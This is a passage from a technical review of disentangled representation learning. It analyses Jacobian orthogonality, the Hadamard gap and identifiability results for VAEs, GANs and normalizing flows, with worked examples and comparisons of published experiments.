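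Random vectors are also a poor model of how images change. Neighbouring pixels usually get brighter or darker together, so an image has far fewer independent directions of change than it has pixels. For example, if a 28-by-28 image can change only in uniform blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, just 49 values are free to vary, and the typical cosine between two random changes rises to $1/\sqrt{49}\approx0.14$. More generally, suppose the random changes average zero and have variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ along their principal directions. The effective number of dimensions is then roughly

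$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. A cosine of 0.1 is what chance gives with 100 effective dimensions. In a digit image, random patches of about three by three pixels would be enough to produce it.

The network adds further overlap. The fully connected generators in the digit experiment pass the latent vector through layers of 256, 512 and 1,024 units before they output 784 pixels. With random weights, the effect of each latent dimension after the first layer is a random vector of 256 numbers, and two such vectors have a typical cosine of 0.06. Each later layer adds more random overlap. If the activation functions are ignored, the typical cosine reaches about 0.09 in the image, two and a half times the value for random pixel vectors.

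An untrained generator with the same architecture is therefore a better baseline, because it includes these effects. Balestriero and colleagues measured their four generators before and after training. The average scores were between 1.74 and 4.41 before training and between 0.89 and 1.15 after, so training made the columns more orthogonal in both GANs and VAEs. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the baseline may depend heavily on how the weights are initialised. The two fully connected generators have the same architecture but started at 4.41 and 2.25.

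Rolínek and colleagues also report the DtO of both random decoders and their trained models. The random decoders scored 0.79 and 0.89 on two synthetic datasets with two factors, 1.86 on dSprites, and 2.11 on MNIST. A DtO of 1 would therefore be worse than random on the synthetic datasets but much better than random on MNIST.

Untrained generators are an imperfect baseline because they do not produce realistic images. Training changes both what the images look like and which latent axes the model uses, and either change can alter the angles. For a generator with a Gaussian latent vector, randomly rotating the trained model's latent space can separate these two effects. The rotated model has the same architecture and smoothness, and it produces the same images with the same probabilities. The calculation takes little compute because it only multiplies existing Jacobians by a rotation matrix.

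In the three-pixel generator, a random rotation gives an average absolute cosine of about 0.13, while the original axes give 0. If the two columns had equal lengths, every rotation would also give 0, and the comparison would correctly show that the score contains no information about the axes. If a trained generator's own axes score clearly better than most rotations, the generator has a preferred set of axes, but those axes may not correspond to factors.

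### The choice of pixel values

Doubling the left pixel's values made brightness and tilt overlap, and ordinary file formats can have a similar effect on all four measures. Image files usually store something close to the square root of the light intensity, because this suits human vision. Suppose the three-pixel generator controls light intensity and its pixels have intensities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Taking square roots multiplies small changes in these pixels by 1, 0.71 and 0.5. The columns for brightness and tilt become (1, 0.71, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.51. If all three pixels had the same intensity, the cosine would stay at 0. The measured angle therefore depends on the file format and on which image the generator is producing.

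The measures do not depend on where the pixels are, because shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image leaves all inner products unchanged. To test whether this also holds for trained models, Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of CelebA images in one fixed order and trained flows on them with a penalty on the Hadamard gap. After they put the pixels back, the learned features matched those from ordinary images, including local ones such as the direction of the eyes.

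This is an advantage if the aim is to avoid assumptions about images, but it makes orthogonality a poor guide to meaning. Any two changes that affect different pixels have a cosine of exactly zero. A generator could use one latent dimension for hair colour on the left side of a head and another for hair colour on the right. Their effects would be orthogonal, although most people would regard hair colour as one factor.

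### Small steps and long traversals

The Jacobian can differ from point to point along a traversal that moves one latent dimension over several standard deviations. Averaging the score over a large sample of latent vectors shows whether the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at most of them, but not whether each latent dimension has the same effect throughout the latent space.

Galperin and Köthe demonstrate this with points that form two crescents in a plane. They trained three flows that fitted the points equally well. In one, the two latent dimensions had orthogonal effects almost everywhere, but they swapped roles between the crescents. One dimension moved points along the upper crescent and across the lower one, while the other did the reverse. In another, one dimension moved points along both crescents and the other moved them across both. Both flows had a low average Hadamard gap, although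 only the second had dimensions with a consistent meaning.

The manifold entropies did distinguish these two flows. The crescents are long and thin, so in the consistent flow one dimension had a high entropy and the other a low one. In the flow with swapped roles, each dimension controlled the length of one crescent and the thickness of the other, so the entropies were similar. But this works only when one factor changes the image more than the other. If both change it by the same amount, the entropies are equal whether or not the dimensions swap roles, and someone has to follow the traversals to detect a swap.

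## Why VAEs become near-orthogonal

If a trained VAE's latent axes score clearly better than random rotations of them, something in its training must have selected those axes. Many researchers credit the prior, whose dimensions are independent, because training towards it penalises total correlation. Others credit the diagonal posterior. The standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by any rotation, so it can't select axes by itself. Rolínek and colleagues worked out how the diagonal posterior can select them.

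### The cost of the encoder's noise

The noise that a VAE adds to the encoder's mean shifts the decoded image. If the noise vector $\varepsilon$ is small, the shift is roughly $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at the mean. Its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|J_j\|^2$$

Expanding the square also produces inner products between different columns, but each is multiplied by the covariance of two noise values, which is zero when the posterior is diagonal.

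Smaller values of $\sigma_j$ would reduce the reconstruction error caused by noise, but they would also increase the KL term, to which each dimension adds $-\log\sigma_j$. Rolínek and colleagues hold the sum of these terms constant, which fixes the product of the $\sigma_j$, and look for the arrangement with the lowest error from noise.

Their example is the small decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), whose squared lengths are 50 and 3. The noise cost is $50\sigma_1^2+3\sigma_2^2$. With the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ fixed, the cost is smallest when its two terms are equal, which means the first dimension has 3/50 of the noise variance of the second. The minimum is $2\sqrt{50\cdot3}\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\approx24.5\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$.

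If the encoder rotates its means by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the means still decode to the same images, but the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the minimum noise penalty rises to 52.4. A rotation of about 5 degrees would make the columns exactly orthogonal and bring the penalty slightly below its unrotated value.

| Latent axes | Squared column lengths | Cosine | Minimum noise cost |
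|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 and 3 | −0.33 | 24.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 0.90 | 52.4 |
| Rotated to be orthogonal | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0 | 23.2 |

The minimum cost depends on the product of the column lengths. A rotation of the latent space changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume they span, so the cost is lowest when the columns are orthogonal and the Hadamard gap is zero. For two columns, the gap equals the log of the ratio of the minimum cost to the lowest cost any rotation can give. Here it is 0.06 for the original axes and 0.82 after the 45-degree rotation.

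A posterior with a full covariance matrix removes this preference. Its noise can be correlated, so the encoder can rotate the noise together with the means, and the minimum loss is 23.2 for every rotation.

### When the argument holds

The argument works only if the noise is small, but many VAEs have some latent dimensions that are almost pure noise. Rolínek and colleagues therefore assume a polarised regime, in which every dimension is either passive or active. A passive dimension has means near 0 and $\sigma_j$ near 1 for every image, and the decoder ignores it. An active dimension has $\sigma_j^2$ far below 1. The rest of the analysis covers only the active dimensions, where $\sigma_j^2$ is negligible next to $-\log\sigma_j^2$ in the KL term (with $\sigma_j=0.1$, the two values are 0.01 and 4.6).

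This assumption seems fairly safe. Rolínek and colleagues trained β-VAEs on five datasets, each with two sizes of latent space, and compared the true KL term with the simplified one. The difference stayed below 3% for the last 91% to 99.9% of training. The value of β still matters. If it is too small, the KL term has almost no effect, and if it is too large, the model shuts down so many dimensions that fewer remain active than there are factors.

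In this regime, they proved that every local minimum of the reconstruction error caused by noise is a global minimum, and that the decoder's columns are orthogonal there. The proof treats the decoder as linear near each encoded image and holds the reconstructions from the means fixed. It also takes the log of each image's error from noise before summing, unlike the actual loss. Without the log, their result applies to one image at a time, with that image's KL term held fixed.

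A larger gap between the theorem and a real network is that the theorem optimizes the rotation separately for each image. A real decoder is a single function, so its Jacobians for different images are linked, and nothing guarantees that they can all have orthogonal columns. The theorem therefore shows that the noise pushes the decoder toward orthogonal columns, but not that training achieves them.

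The push also disappears when the factors change the image by equal amounts, because all rotations then have the same column lengths. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with a linear β-VAE and two independent, uniformly distributed factors. When the factors were equally strong, the average DtO was 0.49, close to the 0.55 of a random rotation, and different runs produced different axes. DtO fell to 0.20 when one factor was 1.2 times as strong as the other, and to 0.01 when it was 1.5 times as strong. Across these three settings, their disentanglement score rose from 0.51 to 0.76 to 0.98.

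This small experiment is good evidence about the wider dispute. The factors were independent and the prior was the same in all three conditions. Because the factors were not Gaussian, a method that looked for independent directions could have found the right axes even when the factors had equal strengths. The VAE found them only when the strengths differed, as PCA would.

### Measurements with a full covariance matrix

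If this mechanism is right, a VAE with a full covariance matrix should have no preferred axes. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a model and a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a prior. The table shows the average DtO, where lower values mean the Jacobian's right singular vectors lie closer to the latent axes. The diagonal models are β-VAEs on the first three datasets and ordinary VAEs on the last two.

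| Dataset | Diagonal posterior | Full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.11 |

On dSprites, the full-covariance model is about as badly aligned as a random decoder (standard deviations 0.14 and 0.11). The disentanglement score also falls, from 0.33 to 0.12. This score resembles MIG, but it replaces mutual information with a measure of how well a nearest-neighbour predictor recovers each factor from a single latent dimension.

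The full-covariance model has the same prior, so the prior alone cannot easily explain these results. They are weaker evidence that VAEs end up orthogonal, because on MNIST the diagonal posterior brings DtO only a quarter of the way from the random value to zero. Some of the remaining distance may come from columns of similar length, which can have a high DtO even when they are nearly perpendicular, but the table does not show how much.

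Columns of similar length could also explain why Balestriero and colleagues found GANs about as orthogonal as VAEs on MNIST, although a GAN has no encoder noise. Comparing the two models' DtO would have been more informative.

### From linear decoders to an exact identity

Later work removed some of these assumptions. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a VAE with a linear decoder $Wz+\mu$ and Gaussian pixel noise of variance $s^2$. They did not need to assume a polarised regime or change the loss. For a given image, the latent vectors that could have produced it have a Gaussian distribution, the true posterior, with covariance

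$$s^2\,(W^{\top}W+s^2I)^{-1}$$

This matrix is diagonal only if the columns of $W$ are orthogonal. The VAE's bound is lower than the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, so an encoder with diagonal covariance can make the two equal only if the columns are orthogonal.

In the three-pixel generator with $s^2=0.1$, the true posterior over brightness and tilt is diagonal. After the 45-degree mixing, the two latent dimensions have a correlation of −0.19 in the true posterior, so the best diagonal approximation loses about 0.02 nats per image. This gives the original axes a real but very small advantage.

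Lucas and colleagues proved that the best solution has the scaled principal components as its columns, if the data have different variances along them. They also showed that the bound adds no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. If the columns are not orthogonal, a tiny rotation towards orthogonality leaves the likelihood unchanged and improves the fit of the posterior. Passive dimensions appear in this model without being assumed, because a component with less variance than the pixel noise gets a column of zeros.

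The result also shows that the preference for orthogonality can keep a VAE from learning the true factors. If Gaussian brightness and lamp factors generate the images, the true columns overlap. They fit the data as well as the orthogonal columns that PCA finds, but in a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior, their loss is about 0.20 nats per image higher as the pixel noise shrinks. The VAE therefore learns PCA's mixtures of brightness and lamp instead of a separate lamp factor.

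Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extended the analysis to nonlinear decoders and other kinds of pixel noise. They approximated the log-likelihood near the encoder's mean by a quadratic function and neglected the decoder's second derivatives. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance 1, the best posterior covariance is then

$$\Sigma\approx\left(I+\tfrac1\beta J^{\top}J\right)^{-1}$$

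The approximation is best for small β, which keeps the noise concentrated. It also applies to posteriors whose covariance is neither diagonal nor full. On MNIST, a posterior that allowed correlations only within blocks of latent dimensions produced a roughly block-diagonal $J^{\top}J$, so dimensions in different blocks had nearly orthogonal effects, while those in the same block could overlap. This could be a way to learn orthogonal subspaces for factors that need several dimensions.

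Kumar and Poole also found that, with a Gaussian prior, a diagonal posterior rules out arbitrary rotations of the solution unless some latent dimensions have equal posterior variances. When they trained small VAEs many times on two-dimensional data, the runs with the best bounds learned the same latent axes. So the scrambled generators in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem generally get a worse VAE bound, even though they produce the same images.

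This is consistent with the large differences between random seeds that Locatello and colleagues found. Kumar and Poole suggest that many of those runs may have stopped before reaching the optimum, or that harmless changes in the latent dimensions may affect the scores. A unique solution can also be the wrong one, as in the lamp example.

The connection to the Hadamard gap becomes explicit in a theorem of Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*. They considered a nonlinear decoder whose pixel noise is close to zero, paired with the best possible encoder, and concluded that

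$$\text{VAE bound}\approx\log p(x)-\Big(\sum_j\log\|J_j\|-\log|\det J|\Big)$$

The last term follows from a short calculation near one image. With pixel noise of variance $s^2$, dimension $j$ adds $\sigma_j^2\|J_j\|^2/(2s^2)$ to the reconstruction loss and about $-\log\sigma_j$ to the KL term. The sum is smallest when $\sigma_j=s/\|J_j\|$. Substituting this value leaves $\log\|J_j\|$ plus a constant, so the total over all dimensions is the sum of the log lengths plus a constant. A rotation doesn't change the volume, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the Hadamard gap.

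The theorem requires an invertible decoder with as many latent dimensions as pixels, and image VAEs don't have one. To check the formula, Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder, at noise variances from 0.1 down to 0.00001. As the noise shrank, the difference between the log-likelihood and the bound approached the Hadamard gap rather than zero.

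Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, argues that the theorem's proof is invalid. One step relies on an inequality of the form $|a^2-b^2|\le(a-b)^2$, which fails for $a=3$ and $b=2$. Another drops a term involving the decoder's second and higher derivatives. The formula is probably still right when the noise is small and the decoder is smooth, because the linear case and the experiment both agree with it.

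Allen's own starting point is an identity that holds without any expansion. For a VAE with Gaussian pixel noise, the best Gaussian posterior for image $x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^{\top}J-\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2G_k\Big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reconstruction error at pixel $k$, and $\nabla^2G_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that pixel's output with respect to the latent dimensions. Kumar and Poole's formula leaves out this second-derivative term. In a decoder made of affine pieces, the term is zero inside each region. But the decoder's slopes change abruptly at the borders between regions, so the term can still matter when the encoder's noise spreads over several regions.

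If $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal, the right-hand side must be diagonal too, but the columns of $J$ need not be orthogonal. The off-diagonal entries of $J^{\top}J$ could cancel those of the second-derivative term, or positive and negative values could cancel in the average over the noise. Allen therefore adds the property that each term is diagonal on its own at every latent vector near the encoded mean. With this property, the columns are orthogonal there, and a second condition on their lengths holds approximately.

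A difficulty also arises before that step, because for a fixed decoder the best diagonal posterior satisfies the identity only in its diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries match only if no posterior with a full covariance matrix would do better. Training the decoder pushes towards this condition but may not reach it. So although the identity is exact, whether it leads to orthogonal columns depends on training. Allen accepts that such qualifications may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is unreliable.

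The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Allen trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions on dSprites, using diagonal and full posteriors and several values of β. With diagonal posteriors, both MIG and the diagonality of the derivative terms broadly increased with β, while full posteriors showed no clear trend. The Jacobian term became visibly more diagonal than the second-derivative term.

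On CelebA, diagonal posteriors produced a sharp division between active and inactive dimensions, and the active ones had more orthogonal effects on the image than dimensions learned with full posteriors. With full posteriors, the size of the effects declined gradually from one dimension to the next, and traversals mixed more properties. Reconstruction quality was similar, so the diagonal posterior seems to have reoriented the latent space without losing much detail.

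A larger β widens the encoder's noise, so the pressure towards orthogonality covers more of the latent space, but the images get blurrier. Allen tried lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites, which gave sharp reconstructions and kept the factors well separated. The axes learned at higher β apparently persist when β is lowered.

### Independence without a diagonal posterior

Simon and colleagues instead study normalizing flows, which have the independent prior but no encoder noise, and so no diagonal posterior. Because a flow is invertible, the divergence between the data and the model's images equals the divergence between the latent vectors and the prior. That divergence is the sum of the total correlation and a term for each dimension's own distribution. Training a flow therefore applies the same pressure towards independence as training a VAE, yet ordinary flows do not disentangle.

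They tested this on synthetic data with six independent factors, using true generators with orthogonal columns.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with a penalty on the Hadamard gap | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The flow argument is convincing evidence that independence is not enough. This already follows from the fact that rotations and scrambled generators can leave total correlation at zero, and the experiment adds that independence combined with the flow's architecture is not enough either. Comparing flows with VAEs gives weaker evidence about the posterior, since these models differ in many other ways. Comparing the two flows is fairer because they differ mainly in the penalty, although the penalty had an advantage because the data's true generators satisfied it.

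Simon and colleagues also removed the diagonal posterior from a β-VAE. They replaced it with a flow posterior, in which an invertible network reshapes the encoder's Gaussian noise into a more flexible distribution. The rest of the architecture and the training procedure stayed the same. The averages over ten random seeds were:

| Score | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow | 3D Shapes, diagonal | 3D Shapes, flow |
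|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Every score fell. The drop in DCI on 3D Shapes is too large for the random seeds to explain, even though the β-VAE runs there varied a lot (standard deviation 0.30). The drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites is small compared with the standard deviation, which is 0.10 in both groups. Simon and colleagues reason that a more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so disentanglement should have improved if independence were what mattered.

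This experiment probably does not isolate orthogonality. A full covariance matrix lets the noise follow any rotation of the latent space, but a flow can also give it curved shapes or several peaks. A flexible enough flow could follow even the nonlinear scrambling in the impossibility theorem, so the experiment removes much more than the preference for perpendicular columns. The new posterior may also change how much information the latent vector carries and how many dimensions stay active, which would affect DCI and MIG regardless of the angles between the columns. All the reported scores compare latent dimensions with labels, so none of them measures whether the columns became less orthogonal.

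The full-covariance experiment of Rolínek and colleagues is a cleaner test because it changes less and measures both DtO and disentanglement. The diagonal posterior could still affect disentanglement partly through the second-derivative term. A more direct test would keep the flow posterior and add a penalty on the Hadamard gap. If this restored the lost disentanglement, orthogonality would be the likely cause.

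The prior still matters. The KL divergence from the prior penalizes precision, and without it the encoder could shrink its noise until the columns were no longer pushed toward orthogonality. The prior also gives the latent dimensions a common scale, so differences in the strength of the factors appear as differences in column length. A non-Gaussian prior can also help select the axes, because rotating it usually changes its shape. Reizinger and colleagues trained a VAE on images of simple sprites and recovered position, size and colour almost perfectly. However, they used a Beta prior and also drew the true factors from a Beta distribution, so both the prior and the posterior could have contributed to the result.

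## Whether orthogonal columns determine the factors

A trained generator can have orthogonal columns and still have the wrong factors. This cannot happen if the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate stretching of each, but orthogonal columns do not guarantee such identifiability, even when the latent dimensions are independent.

### Generators that can rotate freely

The simplest counterexample is a generator that outputs its latent vector unchanged, $G(z)=z$, so the pixels of a two-pixel image are the two latent values. With a standard Gaussian prior, any rotated version $G'(z)=Rz$ produces the same distribution of images, and the columns of $R$ are still perpendicular, so every rotation satisfies both conditions.

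Changing either the prior or the generator removes this freedom to rotate. If the latent vector is uniform on a square, a 45-degree rotation stands the square on one corner. The rotated dimensions are dependent, because one can reach its maximum only when the other is in the middle of its range. If the generator is $(2z_1,z_2)$, the prior can stay Gaussian, because the columns differ in length and the same rotation makes them no longer orthogonal.

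The problem is worse if the latent dimensions can depend on each other in any way. Simon and colleagues point out that the generator $G(z)=z$ can then fit any data. The columns of its Jacobian are always orthogonal, and each pixel becomes a "factor". Orthogonality therefore can't determine the factors without some assumption about which latent vectors occur.

### Ruling out known false solutions

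Gresele and colleagues kept the independence assumption and asked whether orthogonality excludes the standard counterexamples. One of these is the method from nonlinear ICA that takes the first pixel as the first latent dimension, up to stretching, and builds each later dimension to be independent of the earlier pixels. It is known as the Darmois construction. Its generator computes the first pixel from $z_1$ alone, the second from $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so on, so for two pixels the Jacobian has the form

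$$J=\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\b&c\end{pmatrix}$$

The inner product of the columns is $bc$. Since the generator is invertible, $c$ is not zero, so the columns are orthogonal only if $b=0$. In that case each pixel depends on a different latent dimension, so the pixels are independent. With more pixels, the same argument applies to each column in turn, starting from the last. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly dependent, so the Darmois construction always has a positive Hadamard gap for such images. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) extends the result to data with more observed values than latent dimensions, as is usual for images.

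The other counterexample is the scrambling in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which stretches each latent dimension, rotates the result and stretches again. The final stretch usually differs between dimensions, so perpendicular columns usually don't stay perpendicular. Suppose the true generator is $G(z)=z$ with two uniform latent dimensions. After scrambling with the matrix used earlier to illustrate the theorem, the columns are perpendicular at (0.5, 0.5) but have a cosine of 0.22 at (0.5, 0.9). If the factors are Gaussian, the final stretch is constant and the columns can stay perpendicular everywhere.

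*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* reports that the contrast separates a true generator with orthogonal columns from both kinds of false solution. For the rotation-based kind, Gresele and colleagues' proof also assumes that the true generator preserves angles. These results are useful because the two kinds of false solution are the usual reasons for calling nonlinear ICA hopeless. But they do not establish identifiability, because some other false solution could still have orthogonal columns.

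### Conformal generators and orthogonal generators

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, looked for classes of generators in which no false solution exists. Their strongest result covers conformal generators, which preserve all angles between small changes in the latent vector. At any given latent vector, the columns of a conformal generator's Jacobian are orthogonal and equally long.

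They proved that conformal generators with three or more independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, are identifiable up to shifts, sign changes, reordering and one common scale. They proved the same for two factors if each has a bounded range and a density that stays between two positive limits. They extended the result for three or more factors to conformal generators whose latent dimensions have been stretched separately.

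The proof for three or more factors relies on how few conformal maps there are when the number of observed values equals the number of factors. The only ones are combinations of shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions (which swap the inside and outside of a sphere). Many more exist when the images have more pixels than factors, but the condition is still strict. After each factor is stretched separately, all the factors must change the image by the same amount at any given latent vector.

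Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability for orthogonal generators in general. Roughly, this means that one cannot gradually deform the true generator into others while keeping the columns orthogonal, the factors independent and the images unchanged. They left open whether a false solution could exist farther from the true one. Allen overstates the result by saying they showed that orthogonal generators are not identifiable.

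The local result still matters because not every restriction on the Jacobian makes a generator locally identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues showed that volume-preserving generators, whose Jacobians have a constant determinant, are not identifiable even locally.

### Orthogonality when every combination occurs

Simon and colleagues claim global identifiability for a much larger class of orthogonal generators. One result covers independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. The other allows dependent factors if each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but they can still count as separate factors because a heated room on a mountain is possible.

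The proof compares two generators $f$ and $g$ that produce the same images. Let $h$ be the function that converts a latent vector of $g$ into the latent vector of $f$ for the same image. Since both generators have orthogonal columns, the Jacobian of $h$ is

$$J_h=D_f^{-1}\,R\,D_g$$

The diagonal matrices $D_f$ and $D_g$ contain the column lengths, and the orthogonal matrix $R$ relates the column directions of one generator to those of the other. The proof has to show that $R$ only reorders or flips the axes, in the same way everywhere. If so, each latent dimension of $g$ is a stretched version of one latent dimension of $f$.

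It begins by stretching the latent dimensions so that both latent spaces fill a cube. With two dimensions the cube is a square, and $h$ has to map each side onto a whole side. It therefore maps a small step along a side to a step along a side, which is possible only if $R$ reorders or flips the axes there. With more dimensions, each face of the cube fixes one column of $R$. All the columns are fixed along an edge, where all but one of the latent dimensions are at an extreme.

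At a corner, $R$ does not change along any of the edges that meet there, so all its single-dimension derivatives are zero. Simon and colleagues assume that $R$ has no purely joint variation, so if every single-dimension derivative is zero at a point, the mixed derivatives are zero there too. Since $R$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, it must be constant throughout the cube. For independent factors, the argument can leave one fixed rotation, which is removed by allowing at most one Gaussian factor, as in linear ICA.

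Two of the assumptions are mostly technical. The generators have to be analytic, which excludes networks with leaky ReLUs because their slopes jump at the borders between regions. Also, at the boundary of each generator's latent space, an extreme value of one factor must neither cancel the effect of another nor send pixel values to infinity. This excludes the three-pixel generator with a Gaussian latent vector, whose pixel values are unbounded, but it is a mild requirement for factors with bounded ranges.

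The assumption about joint variation matters much more, as a ball on a square field shows. Suppose the sides have length 1, the ball can be anywhere, and the "image" consists of its horizontal and vertical position, $x$ and $y$. Replace the horizontal position with

$$u=x+0.1\,\sin(\pi x)\cos(\pi y)$$

and draw the curves that cross the lines of equal $u$ at right angles. Let $v$ be the height at which the curve through the ball meets the left side of the field. Then $u$ runs from 0 on the left side to 1 on the right, $v$ runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and every combination of the two occurs. The columns are orthogonal everywhere, and the generator is analytic up to and beyond the sides. But at the centre of the field, raising $u$ moves the ball at 17 degrees to the horizontal, so $u$ and $v$ are not just stretched versions of $x$ and $y$.

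Only the assumption about joint variation excludes this case, by prohibiting any class of generators that contains both codes. It does not favor the straight code, since a class with only the curved one would satisfy it equally well. If two generators produce the same images and meet all the other conditions of the result for dependent factors, the assumption holds for them exactly when their latent dimensions already match. The theorem therefore nearly assumes its conclusion. With independent factors, the probabilities restrict the alternatives further, but the proof still depends on the same assumption. The proof does not settle the question that Buchholz and colleagues left open.

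### An experiment with 720 models

Simon and colleagues also tested whether training with an orthogonality penalty recovers known factors. They generated synthetic data from three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent. The true generators all had orthogonal columns. Some were conformal, and others combined polar, elliptic or parabolic coordinates with conformal maps. For each combination, they trained 30 normalizing flows with a penalty on the Hadamard gap and 30 without it, for a total of 720 models.

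Two measures were used to compare the learned dimensions with the true factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned dimension with one factor and averages the rank correlations of the pairs. The nonlinear Amari distance is computed from the slopes of the learned dimensions with respect to the true factors, and is zero only if the two match up to reordering and separate stretching of each dimension.

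All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the penalty greatly improved both measures. It worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. With six independent factors, the MCC averaged 0.71 without the penalty and 0.96 with it, compared with 0.82 for a VAE and 0.89 for a β-TCVAE. Results were worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to the latent space folding over itself during training. They added another penalty near the boundary to discourage this, but it requires some knowledge of the range of the data.

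This is good evidence that orthogonality can help a model find dependent factors, at least when the true effects are orthogonal. But an MCC of 0.96 does not rule out curved codes. If the ball's position is uniformly distributed, the curved dimension $u$ has a correlation of 0.985 with the true horizontal position. The Amari distance tests exact recovery better because it would detect the difference in direction.

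The data also had only as many observed values as factors, unlike images, so the experiment could not show whether the factors people name in photographs have orthogonal effects.

### When the image density factorises

Allen puts the second condition on each generator separately instead of on pairs. The argument begins with the density of the generated images on the surface they form in pixel space. When a generator stretches a small region of latent space, it spreads the same probability over a larger area, so the density falls. The density at an image is the density of its latent vector divided by the volume that the Jacobian columns span. That volume is the product of the singular values $s_i$, and for independent latent dimensions this gives

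$$p_{\text{image}}(G(z))=\prod_i\frac{p_i(z_i)}{s_i(z)}$$

If the columns are orthogonal, $s_i$ is the length of column $i$, and $p_i(z_i)/s_i(z)$ is the density along the curve that the image follows when only $z_i$ changes. Allen calls the images disentangled if these one-dimensional densities are independent factors of the whole density. The numerator $p_i(z_i)$ already depends on one latent dimension only, but $s_i(z)$ may depend on all of them. The definition therefore leads to two conditions:

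- **C1:** the right singular vectors of the Jacobian are the latent axes, which makes its columns orthogonal.
- **C2:** each singular value depends only on its own latent dimension, so $\partial s_i/\partial z_j=0$ whenever $i\neq j$.

Allen proves that a generator is disentangled in this sense exactly when both conditions hold at almost every latent vector. If both hold, each term in the product depends on a single latent dimension. Conversely, the density along each axis is $p_i(z_i)$ divided by the length of column $i$. If these densities multiply to give the image density, as disentanglement requires, the product of the column lengths must equal the volume. The Hadamard gap is then zero, so the columns are orthogonal, and independence of the terms gives C2.

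Together, the conditions are much stronger than orthogonality. Because each column's length depends only on its own dimension, stretching each dimension separately can make all the lengths equal to 1 everywhere. The generator then bends the latent space without stretching it, like rolling up a sheet of paper.

Under these conditions, the image density can reveal the factors even when they are Gaussian. Let $a$ and $b$ be distances along the brightness and tilt directions of the three-pixel generator. With a standard Gaussian latent vector, the log density is a constant minus

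$$\frac12\left(\frac{a^2}{3}+\frac{b^2}{2}\right)$$

The contours of equal density are ellipses because brightness has variance 3 and tilt has variance 2. An ellipse has only one pair of axes, and PCA finds them. If the columns were equally long, the contours would be circles, and every perpendicular pair of directions would fit equally well. Orthogonal columns of different lengths can therefore determine the factors without the non-Gaussianity that ICA requires.

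For nonlinear generators, Allen uses the matrix of second derivatives of the log density on the image surface. Its eigenvectors are the directions of the factors, and they are unique if the eigenvalues differ. In the three-pixel case the eigenvalues are −1/3 and −1/2. The theorem also requires that the true and learned generators both satisfy C1 and C2 and that their image densities match exactly.

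The theorem does not apply when the eigenvalues are equal, even if the factors are identifiable for other reasons. Suppose the factors are uniform and the column lengths are constant. The density is then flat, so its second derivatives are zero and the eigenvectors are arbitrary. Linear ICA could still find the factors, because rotating a uniform square makes its coordinates dependent.

Another limitation arises when the brightness and lamp factors are Gaussian. Allen counts PCA's perpendicular mixtures of the two as the independent components of the data. On this view, the generator's original coordinates do not matter, because the images contain no trace of them. This is correct about the image density, but a user who wants to control the lamp would still consider the result entangled.

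### Radius and angle

Allen's conditions and those of Simon and colleagues disagree about polar coordinates. Suppose the "image" is again a position in the plane, now given by a radius $r$ between 1 and 2 and an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 60 degrees:

$$G(r,\theta)=(r\cos\theta,\;r\sin\theta)$$

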